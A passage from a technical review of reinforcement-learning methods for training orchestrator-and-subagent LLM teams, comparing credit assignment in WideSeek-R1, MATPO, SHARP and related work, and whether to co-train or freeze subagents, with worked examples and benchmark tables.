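If the small team did better, the two advantages are +1 and −1. With a plain sum, the network would mostly learn to avoid what the large team did and learn little from what the small team did well. Dividing by $N_k$ gives both rollouts the same weight. Xu and colleagues also say that the average reduces a common failure in which the orchestrator keeps starting subagents without improving the answer. They may well be right, but their ablations vary only the training data and the model in each role, not the averaging, so the size of the effect is unknown.

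Averaging also shrinks the orchestrator's share of the update as the team grows. Its text has a third of the weight with two subagents and a twenty-first with 20. The trained system starts about 14 subagents per rollout, which gives the orchestrator's text about a fifteenth of the weight. Training therefore reinforces or discourages a decision to split a task 20 ways much more weakly than a decision to split it two ways. This follows from the formula, though Xu and colleagues don't discuss it.

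### Learning from one shared score

With one shared score, a good table also reinforces any subagent that got its cells wrong, as in the shipping example. Training can still correct such a subagent, because its errors lower the score on average, but each score is weak evidence of how well any one subagent did. If ten subagents each fill a tenth of the table and their errors are independent, each subagent's work accounts for only a tenth of the variance in the score. Zhang calls the general problem credit diffusion, and Xu and colleagues list it among their limitations.

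They make one exception to equal credit. When the final table has a valid format, the software leaves out of training the text of any instance that exceeded its context limit or maximum number of turns. A subagent that never finished therefore gets no positive update from a good table that the others produced. It also gets no negative update from a well-formed table that is mostly wrong, because the rule depends on the table's format and not its score. When the format is invalid, the software trains on these unfinished texts so that the network learns to avoid producing them.

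### MATPO: equal weight for every token

Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) had trained one network as both orchestrator and subagent a few months earlier, in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*. In their method, MATPO, the orchestrator delegates one subtask at a time to a subagent, which searches the web and returns a summary. They preferred a shared network partly because separate models need separate software for generating text. They also wanted to see whether a model benefits from experience in more than one role.

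The reward is 0.9 times the correctness of the final answer plus 0.1 times the success rate of tool calls. Half of the tool-call success rate comes from the orchestrator's calls and half from the average success rate of its subagents. If the answer is correct, all of the orchestrator's calls succeed, and the subagents average 80%, the reward is 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.99. The subagents' tool calls can therefore change the reward by at most 0.05, and the change applies to every agent in the rollout.

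Mo and colleagues derive equal credit from the policy gradient itself. As one network wrote both the orchestrator's text and the subagents', the same reward multiplies the gradient of every token. For a shared network with a shared reward, then, equal credit is correct on average, and finer credit can only make the learning less noisy. (The averages in WideSeek-R1 depart from this exact gradient, because they give a token less weight if it comes from a longer text or a bigger team.)

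MATPO, like WideSeek-R1, gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. But MATPO averages over all tokens in the rollout at once, while WideSeek-R1 averages within each instance first. Suppose the orchestrator writes 1,000 tokens, one subagent writes 1,000 and another writes 8,000. Their shares of the rollout's update are 10%, 10% and 80% under MATPO, and a third each under WideSeek-R1. Under WideSeek-R1, each token from a short instance therefore has more influence than each token from a long one.

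Mo and colleagues describe the normalisation in two ways that don't quite agree. In one passage, they normalise rewards over all the orchestrator and subagent texts together. In their account of the software, they normalise over the orchestrators' texts alone and then copy each advantage to the subagents. The difference matters when team sizes vary. Suppose a team with one subagent answers correctly and a team with five answers incorrectly. The mean correctness is 0.5 over the two orchestrators' texts but 0.25 over all eight texts, because the failed rollout counts six times and the successful one twice. mzf666 (2025) confirms in *MATPO*, the project's code page, that subagents receive the same advantage as the orchestrator that called them, which fits either version.

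### What the subagent knows about the joint task

A subagent normally reads only its own subtask, which is a problem when it is rewarded for the final answer. Mo and colleagues therefore repeat the user's question in each subagent's instructions, and they report a substantial gain. They suggest the question guides the subagent towards what the user wants. The run without the repeated question also lacked a filter on search results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the question, although they judge that the filter made little difference.

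Mo and colleagues also found that each subagent needs to finish with a summary. Without one, its last message might be an unfinished tool call, or reasoning that distracts the orchestrator. Even with summaries, the orchestrator sometimes identified a problem in a report but then followed the wrong lead anyway. They suspect this happens because the software presents reports as messages from the user, which the model may tend to defer to.

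On three benchmarks, they compared MATPO with GRPO training of a single agent, both starting from Qwen3-14B-base. FN572 (2026), in *MATPO-PR*, the code page of a follow-up project, gives a later rerun of the same comparison:

| Benchmark | Single agent, original | MATPO, original | Single agent, rerun | MATPO, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text | 32.2 | 42.6 | 33.9 | 36.9 |
| WebWalkerQA | 30.1 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.3 |
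| FRAMES | 56.2 | 63.6 | 57.3 | 62.1 |

MATPO leads every time, but its lead on GAIA-text fell from 10.4 points to 3.0, which is about three questions out of 103. FN572 attributes the changed scores to a change in the search service's interface. The original models also trained for 180 steps and the rerun models for 120. Mo and colleagues observed the single agent getting worse after step 120 on two of the benchmarks, so part of the original lead could come from that decline. Neither comparison includes a trained orchestrator with frozen subagents, so they can help decide whether to use a team but not which roles to train.

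### Finer credit on a shared network

Two later methods keep MATPO's shared network but try to assign credit more precisely. In MATPO-PR, the orchestrator attempts a full answer after each subagent returns, using only the information it has so far. A grader scores these attempts, and the trainer combines their scores with the final reward when it computes the advantages. If the answer first becomes correct after the third report, the scores show that. The attempts stay outside the main rollout, so they don't affect what the orchestrator does next. In the rerun, MATPO-PR outperformed MATPO by 4.0 points on GAIA-text, 2.8 on WebWalkerQA and 2.1 on FRAMES.

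*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) proposes a method named SHARP, which estimates what each subagent contributed. The software removes one subagent's work from the rollout and compares the results:

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\text{rollout}) - R(\text{rollout without subagent } m)$$

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, SHARP gives a subagent a credit of 1 if removing it makes a right answer wrong, −1 if removing it makes a wrong answer right, and 0 if removing it changes nothing. The orchestrator's credit is proportional to the average of its subagents' credits, with negative credits set to zero. SHARP adds each agent's credit to the shared reward and a score for valid tool calls, then normalises each agent's total separately.

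The name refers to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a member's contribution over every possible smaller team. SHARP only removes one subagent from the full team, which gives a different result when work overlaps. If two subagents both find the decisive fact, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both get zero credit. Their Shapley values would be one half each. An orchestrator could therefore lose credit for sensibly sending two subagents to check the same figure.

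With Qwen3-8B as the base model, SHARP averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks and MATPO averaged 30.8. SHARP led by 3.8 points on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, but by only 0.2 on FRAMES. Finer credit seems to help somewhat, but a shared network trained with equal credit scores nearly as high on average.

### The three methods compared

| | M-GRPO | WideSeek-R1 | MATPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose weights change | An orchestrator network and a separate subagent network | One network that plays both roles | One network that plays both roles |
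| Reward that reaches the subagent | 0.1 own format, 0.4 final answer, 0.5 judge's rating of the subtask | Score of the final table, with small terms for format, tool use and length | 0.9 final answer, 0.1 tool-call success across both roles |
| How credit is split | A separate advantage for each subagent text, relative to all subagent texts for the question | One advantage per rollout, with equal weight for each instance | One advantage per rollout, with equal weight for each token |

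## Why can co-training be unstable, and does freezing cure it?

Co-training can go wrong in four ways. A shared score can reward a role for bad work or penalise it for good work. Each role has to adapt to other roles that are also changing. Using the same reward normalisation for every role may suit some but not others. One role may stop contributing while another does the whole task. Moonshot froze the subagents of K2.5 to avoid ambiguous credit and unstable training. The question is how serious these four problems are and which of them freezing removes.

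### Credit noise

Suppose a task needs four facts, and a different subagent looks up each one. Each subagent succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the final answer is right only if all four facts are. The team then succeeds in $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of rollouts. In the other 59%, every subagent gets a negative advantage, including those that did their part correctly. The probability that a given subagent was right, although the team failed, is

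$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{team failed}) = \frac{0.8 \times (1 - 0.8^3)}{1 - 0.8^4} = \frac{0.390}{0.590} \approx 0.66$$

So about two thirds of the work that training penalises in failed rollouts was correct.

If any three of the four facts are enough, the team succeeds 82% of the time, but training now also rewards some wrong subagent texts. Half of the successful rollouts have four correct subagents and half have exactly three, so 12.5% of the rewarded subagent texts are wrong.

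| | All four needed | Three of four suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Team succeeds | 41% | 82% |
| Correct texts, as a share of subagent texts in failed rollouts | 66% | 46% |
| Wrong texts, as a share of subagent texts in successful rollouts | 0% | 12.5% |
| Average advantage of a correct text | +0.21 | +0.20 |
| Average advantage of a wrong text | −0.83 | −0.80 |

The last two rows come from applying GRPO's formula to a large group of rollouts. Correct work gets a positive advantage on average and wrong work gets a negative one, so training pushes the subagents in the right direction over many rollouts. But individual updates are unreliable, because a correct text gets a negative advantage 49% of the time when all four facts are needed.

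The problem worsens as the team grows. With ten subagents that must all be right, the team succeeds in 11% of rollouts, and the average advantage of a correct text falls from 0.21 to 0.09. Training would need roughly six times as many rollouts to distinguish correct from wrong work equally well. This is the credit diffusion that Zhang describes. It could be severe at the scale Moonshot reports for K2.5, which is up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps.

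Noise of this kind mostly makes learning slow and expensive. It doesn't by itself explain why a training run would break down.

### A moving target

Co-training keeps changing how the subagents respond to a given instruction, so what the orchestrator has learned about them can go out of date. This is called non-stationarity, and it's an old problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The usual proofs that a single learner converges, such as those for Q-learning, assume an environment with fixed probabilities, which isn't the case when other agents in it are also learning.

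For example, suppose the shipping table needs revenues in dollars, but the sources use local currencies. The subagent sometimes converts a figure before reporting it, and the orchestrator sometimes converts the figure it receives. The report doesn't mention the currency. The cell is right only if exactly one of them converts. If the orchestrator converts with probability p and the subagent with probability q, the success rate is

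$$J(p, q) = p(1 - q) + q(1 - p)$$

If the orchestrator and the subagent both start with a 0.6 probability of converting, each does better by converting less, because the other usually converts.

| Update | p | q | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 48% |
| Only the orchestrator changes | 0.2 | 0.6 | 56% |
| Only the subagent changes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 56% |
| Both change | 0.2 | 0.2 | 32% |

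Either change alone would help, but together they do harm. In the next round, both roles learn to convert more often and may overshoot again.

Smaller steps avoid this. If both probabilities fall only to 0.59, the success rate rises slightly, to 48.4%. When all roles share a reward, small simultaneous updates climb the gradient of a single joint objective, so a changing partner isn't a problem in principle. The danger comes from large steps and from data that an earlier version of the team produced, which fits Hong and colleagues' finding that synchronised training worked better. Roles with different rewards, as in M-GRPO, don't have this guarantee because their updates don't climb the same objective.

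Freezing the subagent at q = 0.6 gives the orchestrator a stable problem. The orchestrator then learns never to convert, and the success rate settles at 60%. Co-training could reach 100% if one role always converted and the other never did, but it might oscillate on the way.

Classical multi-agent methods often handle changing partners with a central critic, a network used only in training that estimates future reward from what all the agents observe and do. Given every agent's action, the probabilities of what happens next stay the same even when the agents' policies change. Zhang lists MADDPG and MAPPO among these methods. GRPO has no critic, but it computes a new baseline from each group of rollouts, so the baseline at least reflects the current team.

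### Reward scales that differ between roles

An orchestrator writes in every rollout, whereas a subagent writes only when called. If the orchestrator calls a subagent more often in low-reward rollouts, the subagent's texts have a lower average reward than the rollouts as a whole. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how this difference can inflate a role's updates when GRPO normalises the shared reward once across all roles.

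Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the rollouts in a group. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the same quantities over the texts of agent k, so that a rollout counts once for each text the agent wrote in it. The mean squared size of the agent's gradient is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_k\|^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\,\|z_k\|^2 \cdot \frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

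where $z_k$ is the gradient before multiplication by the advantage. The fraction is the agent's mean squared advantage. It equals 1 when the agent's rewards have the same mean and spread as the group's, and it grows as they diverge. The formula ignores clipping and a covariance term that Feng and colleagues describe as usually much smaller.

Take a group of five rollouts, of which four succeed with reward 1 and one fails with reward 0. A search agent writes one text in a successful rollout and three in the failed one, and the other successful rollouts don't use it:

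| | One normalisation for all roles | Separate normalisation for the search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.25 and 0.43 |
| Advantage of the text in the successful rollout | +0.50 | +1.73 |
| Advantage of each text in the failed rollout | −2.00 | −0.58 |
| Average advantage | −1.38 | 0 |
| Mean squared advantage | 3.06 | 1 |

With one shared normalisation, the search agent's updates are larger and mostly negative. The shift in the average adds variance to the gradient but doesn't change its expected direction. Dr. MAS replaces μ and σ with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, which brings the mean squared advantage back to 1.

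This mismatch can't explain the largest spikes on its own. In a group of N rollouts, no reward can lie more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. With N = 5, as in the search experiments of Feng and colleagues, the fraction is therefore at most 4, which would double the typical gradient. But in their worst run, the search agent's gradient norm passed 80 before becoming undefined. Oversized updates may have started the failure, but $z_k$ probably also grew as the model deteriorated.

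Feng and colleagues tested two kinds of team. For mathematics, a solver proposes answers and a verifier accepts them or asks for another attempt. For search, a verifier decides whether the team has enough evidence, then calls either a search agent or an answer agent. This verifier is the closest role to an orchestrator, although it only routes the work and doesn't write subtasks. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts per question, in per cent:

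| Task and model | Single trained agent | Shared network, one normalisation | Shared network, per agent | Separate networks, one normalisation | Separate networks, per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

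Per-agent normalisation scored higher than a single normalisation in all eight comparisons, and gave much smoother gradients in the runs for which Feng and colleagues plot them. But only one of the eight teams trained with a single normalisation collapsed, the 7B search team with separate networks. Six of the other seven beat the single agent, and the seventh scored 0.6 points below it. Ordinary GRPO therefore seems risky for co-training, though far from certain to fail. It's hard to estimate how often it would fail from one score for each configuration.

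The collapsed run also accounts for most of the headline result, a 15.2% relative improvement on search. The average gain is 5.3 points, but only 1.8 without that run. The same run is the baseline for an ablation in which either of two changes alone prevented most of the damage. A per-agent mean raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, and a per-agent standard deviation raised it to 42.9.

Some co-training methods avoid or reduce this weakness. M-GRPO normalises each role separately. In WideSeek-R1, Xu and colleagues use one normalisation for all roles but average over instances, so large failed teams can't lower the subagents' average reward nearly as much.

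### One role stops contributing

In the collapsed search run, the team learned to stop calling the search agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the high gradient norms. The verifier may have been right to avoid the search agent if training had already ruined that agent's output.

A role can also fade out more gradually. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang who wrote the survey) reports this in ReMA, an earlier method for co-training two roles on one network. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. They take turns on a mathematics problem, and the final result determines the advantage of every turn. Unlike a typical subagent, the reasoning agent can read the whole conversation.

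Zhang and colleagues measure a turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to that turn and seeing how much its predictions for the next turn change. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. As ReMA trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. The reasoning agent often left its turn blank, or merely summarised or copied what the other agent had written. Zhang and colleagues call such an agent lazy.

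Accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised accuracy only to 75.6%. After 150 training steps, ReMA's reward dropped to zero.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to ReMA's training objective, which divides each rollout's update by its number of turns. Suppose two conversations start identically and both succeed, one after three turns and the other after six. Each turn in the shorter conversation gets a weight of 1/3, and each turn in the longer one gets 1/6. Training therefore reinforces the choice that led to the shorter conversation twice as strongly as the choice that led to the longer one. Conversations with blank or trivial turns tended to be shorter early in training, so the weighting would favour laziness.

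Their argument is weaker for failed conversations. They write that training penalises a short failure less than a long one, but their theorem implies the opposite, because the larger weight on short conversations also applies to negative advantages. If short and long conversations succeed equally often, the extra reward for short successes and the extra penalty for short failures cancel on average. Dividing by the number of turns mainly amplifies the existing training signal from short conversations, so it promotes laziness only when short conversations score above average.

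WideSeek-R1 gives some further evidence against a simple link. It divides by the number of instances, and its trained orchestrator still starts about 14 subagents per rollout.

The repaired method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by turns and adds two rewards. One depends on each turn's influence on the next, averaged over similar turns in other rollouts. The other teaches the reasoning agent when to discard its earlier work and start again. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks were:

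| Method | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Two roles, no training | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two roles, trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Single agent, trained with GRPO | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two roles, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

ReMA's training helped on average, but less than training a single agent did. With Dr. MAMR, the reasoning agent's influence increased during training and the reward stayed stable. In ablations on four benchmarks, restoring the division by turns lowered scores by 1.6 to 7.5 points, and removing the influence reward lowered them by 1.8 to 10.0. Some of these differences represent only a few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so its drop of 6.7 points in both ablations amounts to two. Still, removing the division wasn't enough by itself, which fits the gap in the theory.

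### What freezing leaves unsolved

Freezing the subagents prevents all updates to them, both mistaken and useful, and leaves only one role to normalise. But the orchestrator still learns from a noisy score. In the example with four subagents, a perfect plan fails 59% of the time because at least one subagent makes a mistake.

Suppose each subagent succeeds with probability 0.8 when given careful instructions and 0.7 when given vague ones. The team succeeds 41% of the time with careful instructions and 24% with vague ones. If training compares one rollout of each kind, the careful rollout scores higher 31% of the time, the vague one scores higher 14% of the time, and they tie the other 55%. The orchestrator can learn to give careful instructions, but it needs many rollouts.

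The decision to delegate is harder to evaluate, because a successful rollout with subagents doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded alone. Zhang argues that this makes credit for the orchestrator's decisions fundamentally harder to assign than credit for a subagent's work. Isolating the effect of one decision requires branching rollouts like those in E³-Orch, and freezing doesn't provide them.

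Freezing the subagents removes the moving target, at least while their checkpoint stays the same. Even so, *Kimi K2.5* describes the feedback from independently running subagents as "delayed, sparse, and non-stationary". Moonshot doesn't explain "non-stationary", but it may refer to the switch from small subagents to larger ones.

Frozen subagents can't learn to be lazy, but the orchestrator can still stop using them, which is why Moonshot needed a separate reward against serial collapse. An orchestrator can also send nearly all its work to one subagent that is slightly better than the rest. Zhang lists this as a recurring failure under shared rewards and found no general fix. Freezing doesn't stop the orchestrator from favouring one subagent, but it may limit the damage when subagents have separate weights, because the favoured subagent doesn't improve further by getting all the training.

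Neither Feng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report a case where co-training failed but orchestrator-only training succeeded with the same models, tasks and computing budget. Such a result would strengthen the case for freezing. Both groups compare co-trained teams with one another and with single agents, while Moonshot compares its swarm with single agents. In both documented collapses, changing the training objective kept co-training stable without freezing any role. The collapses are good evidence against applying single-agent GRPO unchanged to a team, but they don't show that the subagents had to be frozen.

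## Which design performs better when the two are compared directly?

Hong and colleagues compared the two designs using the same models and tasks, and co-training did better, though it's hard to tell by how much. But a clinical study found almost no benefit from improving the subagents as well as the orchestrator. The results probably differ because the value of co-training depends on which role limits the team's performance.

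### Three ways to train a search team

Hong and colleagues started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters. After a first stage in which both roles learned the output formats, they compared three ways of continuing on harder questions, generated from larger graphs of linked facts:

- Co-training updated both networks with M-GRPO.
- Orchestrator-only training updated the orchestrator with ordinary GRPO and kept the subagent as it was at the end of the first stage.
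- A single agent did both the planning and the searching, after its own separate training on formats.

Hong and colleagues tested the systems every 25 training steps on three benchmarks: GAIA; XBench-DeepSearch, which covers tasks such as fact-checking and comparing sources; and WebWalkerQA, where the answer is somewhere within a website. They averaged each score over three inference runs. Co-training scored higher than orchestrator-only training on all three benchmarks throughout the second stage. It also had the highest rewards during training, followed by orchestrator-only training and then the single agent.

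Hong and colleagues present these results as curves, so the size of the lead isn't clear. They add smoothed versions of the reward curves to show the trend because the raw curves are noisy. Averaging three inference runs reduces the effect of luck in answering the questions, but it doesn't show how much the result would change if they trained each system again.

The subagent was frozen only in the second stage so that the comparison would measure how well the systems answered, not how well they followed formats. That is sensible, but it means the frozen subagent had already had some joint training. The experiment therefore tests whether to keep training a subagent that has learned the formats. Orchestrator-only training from the start might have done worse.

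The co-trained system also learned from another language model's ratings of the subagent's work, which determined half of the subagent's reward. The orchestrator-only system didn't use these ratings because its subagent wasn't being trained. Some of the co-trained system's lead may therefore come from the ratings rather than from co-training itself. Testing a co-trained system rewarded only for format and the final answer would have separated the two effects.

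Hong and colleagues also found that synchronised training earned higher rewards than an earlier version of M-GRPO. They changed both the freshness of the data and the number of subagent texts per rollout, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Co-training had therefore been improved at least once before it was compared with orchestrator-only training, and it's unclear whether the earlier version would also have won.

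### Swapping trained and untrained models

Xu and colleagues asked a similar question about WideSeek-R1. They tested all four ways of assigning their co-trained model and the original Qwen3-4B to the orchestrator and subagent roles, but did not train any role alone. They ran each combination four times on each of the 200 tasks in WideSearch.

The team's F1 score over individual cells rose from 31.2% with the original model in both roles to 40.0% with the trained model in both. Using the trained model only as the orchestrator or only as the subagents gave part of this improvement, and the amount was about the same in either case. The F1 score over whole rows, which counts a row only if every cell matches, rose from 8.4% to 15.3% with the same change in both roles. On this measure, trained subagents helped more than a trained orchestrator. Perhaps the trained orchestrator mainly got more of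 the table filled in, while the trained subagents made more rows completely correct.

Trained subagents also led to more error-free tables, but this difference means little. Even with both roles trained, only 0.4% of attempts produced one, or about three out of 800.

Xu and colleagues' experiment supports the conclusion that training improved the model in both roles and that the improvements add up. It doesn't establish their stronger conclusion, that joint optimisation is necessary for the best performance, because it can't show how well orchestrator-only training would have worked. An orchestrator trained with the original subagents might have learned to work around their weaknesses, making it a better match for them than the co-trained one. But the co-trained orchestrator's weights were also trained on the subagents' searches, which may have made it a better orchestrator. These two effects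 would bias the comparison in opposite directions.

The trained team also did much more work at test time. It started 14.1 subagents per task on average, compared with 7.2 for the untrained team, and took 91.0 turns instead of 23.2. But more searching alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Xu and colleagues fixed the number of turns and varied the number of parallel subagents, the trained team kept improving up to ten subagents, while the untrained team improved at first but had begun to decline by ten. Xu and colleagues think that conflicting reports overwhelmed the untrained orchestrator. Better subagents would also have produced fewer conflicts, so training either role could account for the difference.

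They also trained a single agent on the same data, which helps separate the benefit of training from the benefit of having a team:

| Cell F1 on WideSearch | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 31.2 |
| After training | 28.1 | 40.0 |

Training added 8.0 points to the single agent's score and 8.8 to the team's. The team led by 11.1 points before training and 11.9 after, so most of its final lead existed before training.

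The training data also mattered. Xu and colleagues trained the team on large tables, on multi-step questions with short answers, or on an equal mixture of the two, using the same number of examples each time. The mixture did best on all three measures. Xu and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator learns to coordinate parallel work from the tables, while the subagents learn to search from the multi-step questions. If so, the result of comparing the two designs could depend on the training tasks, since an orchestrator trained only on the multi-step questions would get little practice at dividing work.

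### Why the WideSearch ranking doesn't settle the question

On WideSearch, Xu and colleagues also report a score of 28.7% for AgentFlow, in which only the planner is trained. It is tempting to read the 11.3-point gap between AgentFlow and WideSeek-R1 as the benefit of co-training. But the untrained Qwen3-4B team scored 31.2%, so it was already ahead of AgentFlow. The systems differ in too many other ways:

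| System | Base model | Roles trained | Cell F1 on WideSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSeek-R1 | Qwen3-4B | Both | 40.0 |
| The same team without training | Qwen3-4B | None | 31.2 |
| AgentFlow | Qwen2.5-7B | Planner | 28.7 |
| MiroFlow | Qwen3-8B | None | 23.7 |
| OWL | Qwen3-8B | None | 20.2 |

AgentFlow used an older model and different training data, and its search tool ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xu and colleagues ran the published MiroFlow and OWL workflows on an untrained model.

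The ranking also changes with the task. On seven standard question-answering benchmarks, AgentFlow averaged 61.0% and WideSeek-R1 averaged 59.0%. Four of AgentFlow's seven scores come from its original paper, so this comparison isn't controlled either. Neither ranking isolates the effect of training the subagents.

### Which role is holding the team back?

A simple model shows why the same choice could matter a lot in one system and very little in another. Suppose a team succeeds only if the orchestrator plans well and the subagents return the right facts, and suppose that these are independent. The probability of success is then the product of the two probabilities. Here are two teams that both start at 45%:

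| | Weak orchestrator | Weak subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% |
| After orchestrator-only training | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 48% |
| After co-training | 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% | 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% |

Training only the orchestrator gives the first team nearly all the benefit and the second team almost none. Real orchestrators can partly make up for weak subagents, for instance by sending several of them the same question, so the difference between teams will usually be smaller.

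Hong and colleagues' result fits the second column fairly well. The subagent does all the searching in their system, so a better subagent should help on questions that need difficult searches.

Li and colleagues gained 17.2 points by training only AgentFlow's planner, which shows that planning had been a serious weakness. Training the other roles might still add to that gain. In *E³-Orch*, by contrast, the small executors had clearly been limiting the team, since its GAIA score more than doubled when GPT-5-mini replaced them.

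Before training, developers sometimes judge which design will perform better. *CODA* (2025) describes a computer-use system in which a planner decides what to do and an executor turns the plan into actions. Its developers found that the executor already carried out well-structured plans accurately on a range of software, so they used reinforcement learning only on the planner. This finding is a good reason to expect little benefit from training the executor, but that still needs testing.

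*Heterogeneous Agentic Coevolution* (2026) tests a system that combines a language model agent with a specialist model for each field, leaving one part out of the optimisation at a time. The part that mattered more varied by task. On product recommendations, the score was 0.0706 with every part optimised, 0.0622 without agent optimisation and 0.0641 without specialist optimisation, so the agent mattered slightly more. The specialist mattered more in predicting the functions of proteins, where the score fell from 0.6745 to 0.6520 without agent optimisation and to 0.6310 without specialist optimisation. It also mattered more in a search for new materials, where the scores were 0.6502 and 0.6395 respectively.

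The specialists were models of shopping sequences, proteins and crystals, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language model subagents. But the simple model predicts this variation. There may be no general answer to how much performance a developer loses by freezing the subagents.

### A clinical team with better subagents

Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, studied a task where the subagents' skill seems to matter little for the final answer. The agents must rate the strength of evidence that a gene causes a disease on a five-level scale. The orchestrator, called the supervisor, reads abstracts and chooses which articles to send to six subagents, each of which looks for one category of experimental evidence.

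Lee and colleagues trained the supervisor with GRPO for five epochs on 931 gene–disease pairs, then tested it on 220 pairs assessed by other expert panels. Half of the reward depended on the final classification and half on whether the supervisor had sent the right articles to the right subagents. They then kept the trained supervisor and replaced the frozen subagents with ones fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. The table shows how often the final classification was correct, in per cent:

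| Base model | Untrained supervisor, frozen subagents | Trained supervisor, frozen subagents | Trained supervisor, fine-tuned subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.4 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 71.8 | 70.9 |

Training the supervisor made an enormous difference. Fine-tuning the subagents changed the result by nothing, by four more correct cases and by two fewer. With 220 cases, each of these scores has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the changes could easily be chance. (The paper's abstract gives 75.0% for the 4B supervisor, but the results table gives 73.2%. The higher figure matches the team with fine-tuned subagents.)

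The subagents' own work improved slightly at best. One measure compares the types of evidence the team found with those human experts had recorded. Its F1 score rose by 2.2 points for the smallest model, fell by 0.8 for the middle one and stayed the same for the largest. Lee and colleagues describe synergistic gains from training both roles but also conclude that training only the supervisor achieves comparable results, which fits the numbers better.

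One reason for the small effect is that the supervisor could often classify a case correctly without good evidence. In a run that rewarded only the final classification, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 31.4% to 78.6%, while its evidence F1 fell from 35.3% to 18.4%. Better subagents can't improve the classification much if it depends so little on their findings. A single agent trained with the combined reward did slightly better still, at 78.2% to 79.5%. The team's main advantage was a clearer record of the evidence for clinicians to check.

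The subagents learned by imitation and the supervisor didn't adapt to them afterwards, so this isn't a test of full co-training. The supervisor hadn't trained with the frozen subagents either. To save computation, Lee and colleagues gave it the experts' recorded findings in place of subagent reports, so it couldn't learn how the real subagents went wrong. Reinforcement learning might also have improved the subagents more than imitation did. Still, the result suggests that better subagents don't help much on this task.

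### Training together or apart

Some studies report much larger benefits from joint training, but they compare it with training each role in isolation. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) tests a team of two Qwen3-1.7B agents on a path-planning task. An untrained single agent scored 5.0%. Two agents trained separately scored 11.0% and 14.5% individually and 16.0% as a team, while two agents trained together scored 96.0%. Swapping the jointly trained models between roles reduced the score to 6.0%, so they had learned very different jobs.

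The 80-point gap is strong evidence for training inside the team, as both designs do, but it doesn't measure the effect of freezing one role. Under orchestrator-only training, the orchestrator still works with its subagents and learns from the team's result. In the separate training runs, neither agent worked with the other or learned from the team's result.

*PilotRL* (2025) makes a similar comparison between training a single model to plan and carry out the plan and training a separate model for each job. The separate models performed 5.63% worse. Both versions trained both roles, so this result concerns whether the roles should share weights and learn together. It doesn't show how a system with a frozen executor would compare.

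In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and Guo (2025) trained models to discuss a question over several turns after each had answered it alone. A verifier scored the answers and rewarded useful corrections and persuasive arguments. They found that training individual models alone was not enough to produce effective collaboration, whereas co-training improved collaboration and helped on unfamiliar types of tasks. But the models in a discussion are equals, so a single trained model has to persuade the others, while an orchestrator decides what its subagents work on and what to do with their reports. Training one role alone may therefore be less of a handicap when that role is the orchestrator.

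Experiments on fixed pipelines offer a closer parallel to freezing some roles during training. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MMOA-RAG, a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. One module rewrites the question, another selects documents and a third writes the answer. Its developers trained all three together, which worked best, then repeated the training with a different module left untrained each time. Leaving the document selector untrained reduced performance least, because the answer module had learned to ignore some of the irrelevant text. Leaving the answer module untrained gave the worst result on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and noticeably slowed learning.

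An earlier system, *RAG-DDR* (2024), showed the same pattern. It has one module that filters documents and another that writes the answer. Training only the answer module produced most of the gain, and training the filter as well added little. An orchestrator also writes the final answer, so these results give some support to training it alone. But they probably understate what subagents contribute, because filtering a document is a much smaller job than spending 20 turns looking for one.

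### Cost and the strength of the evidence

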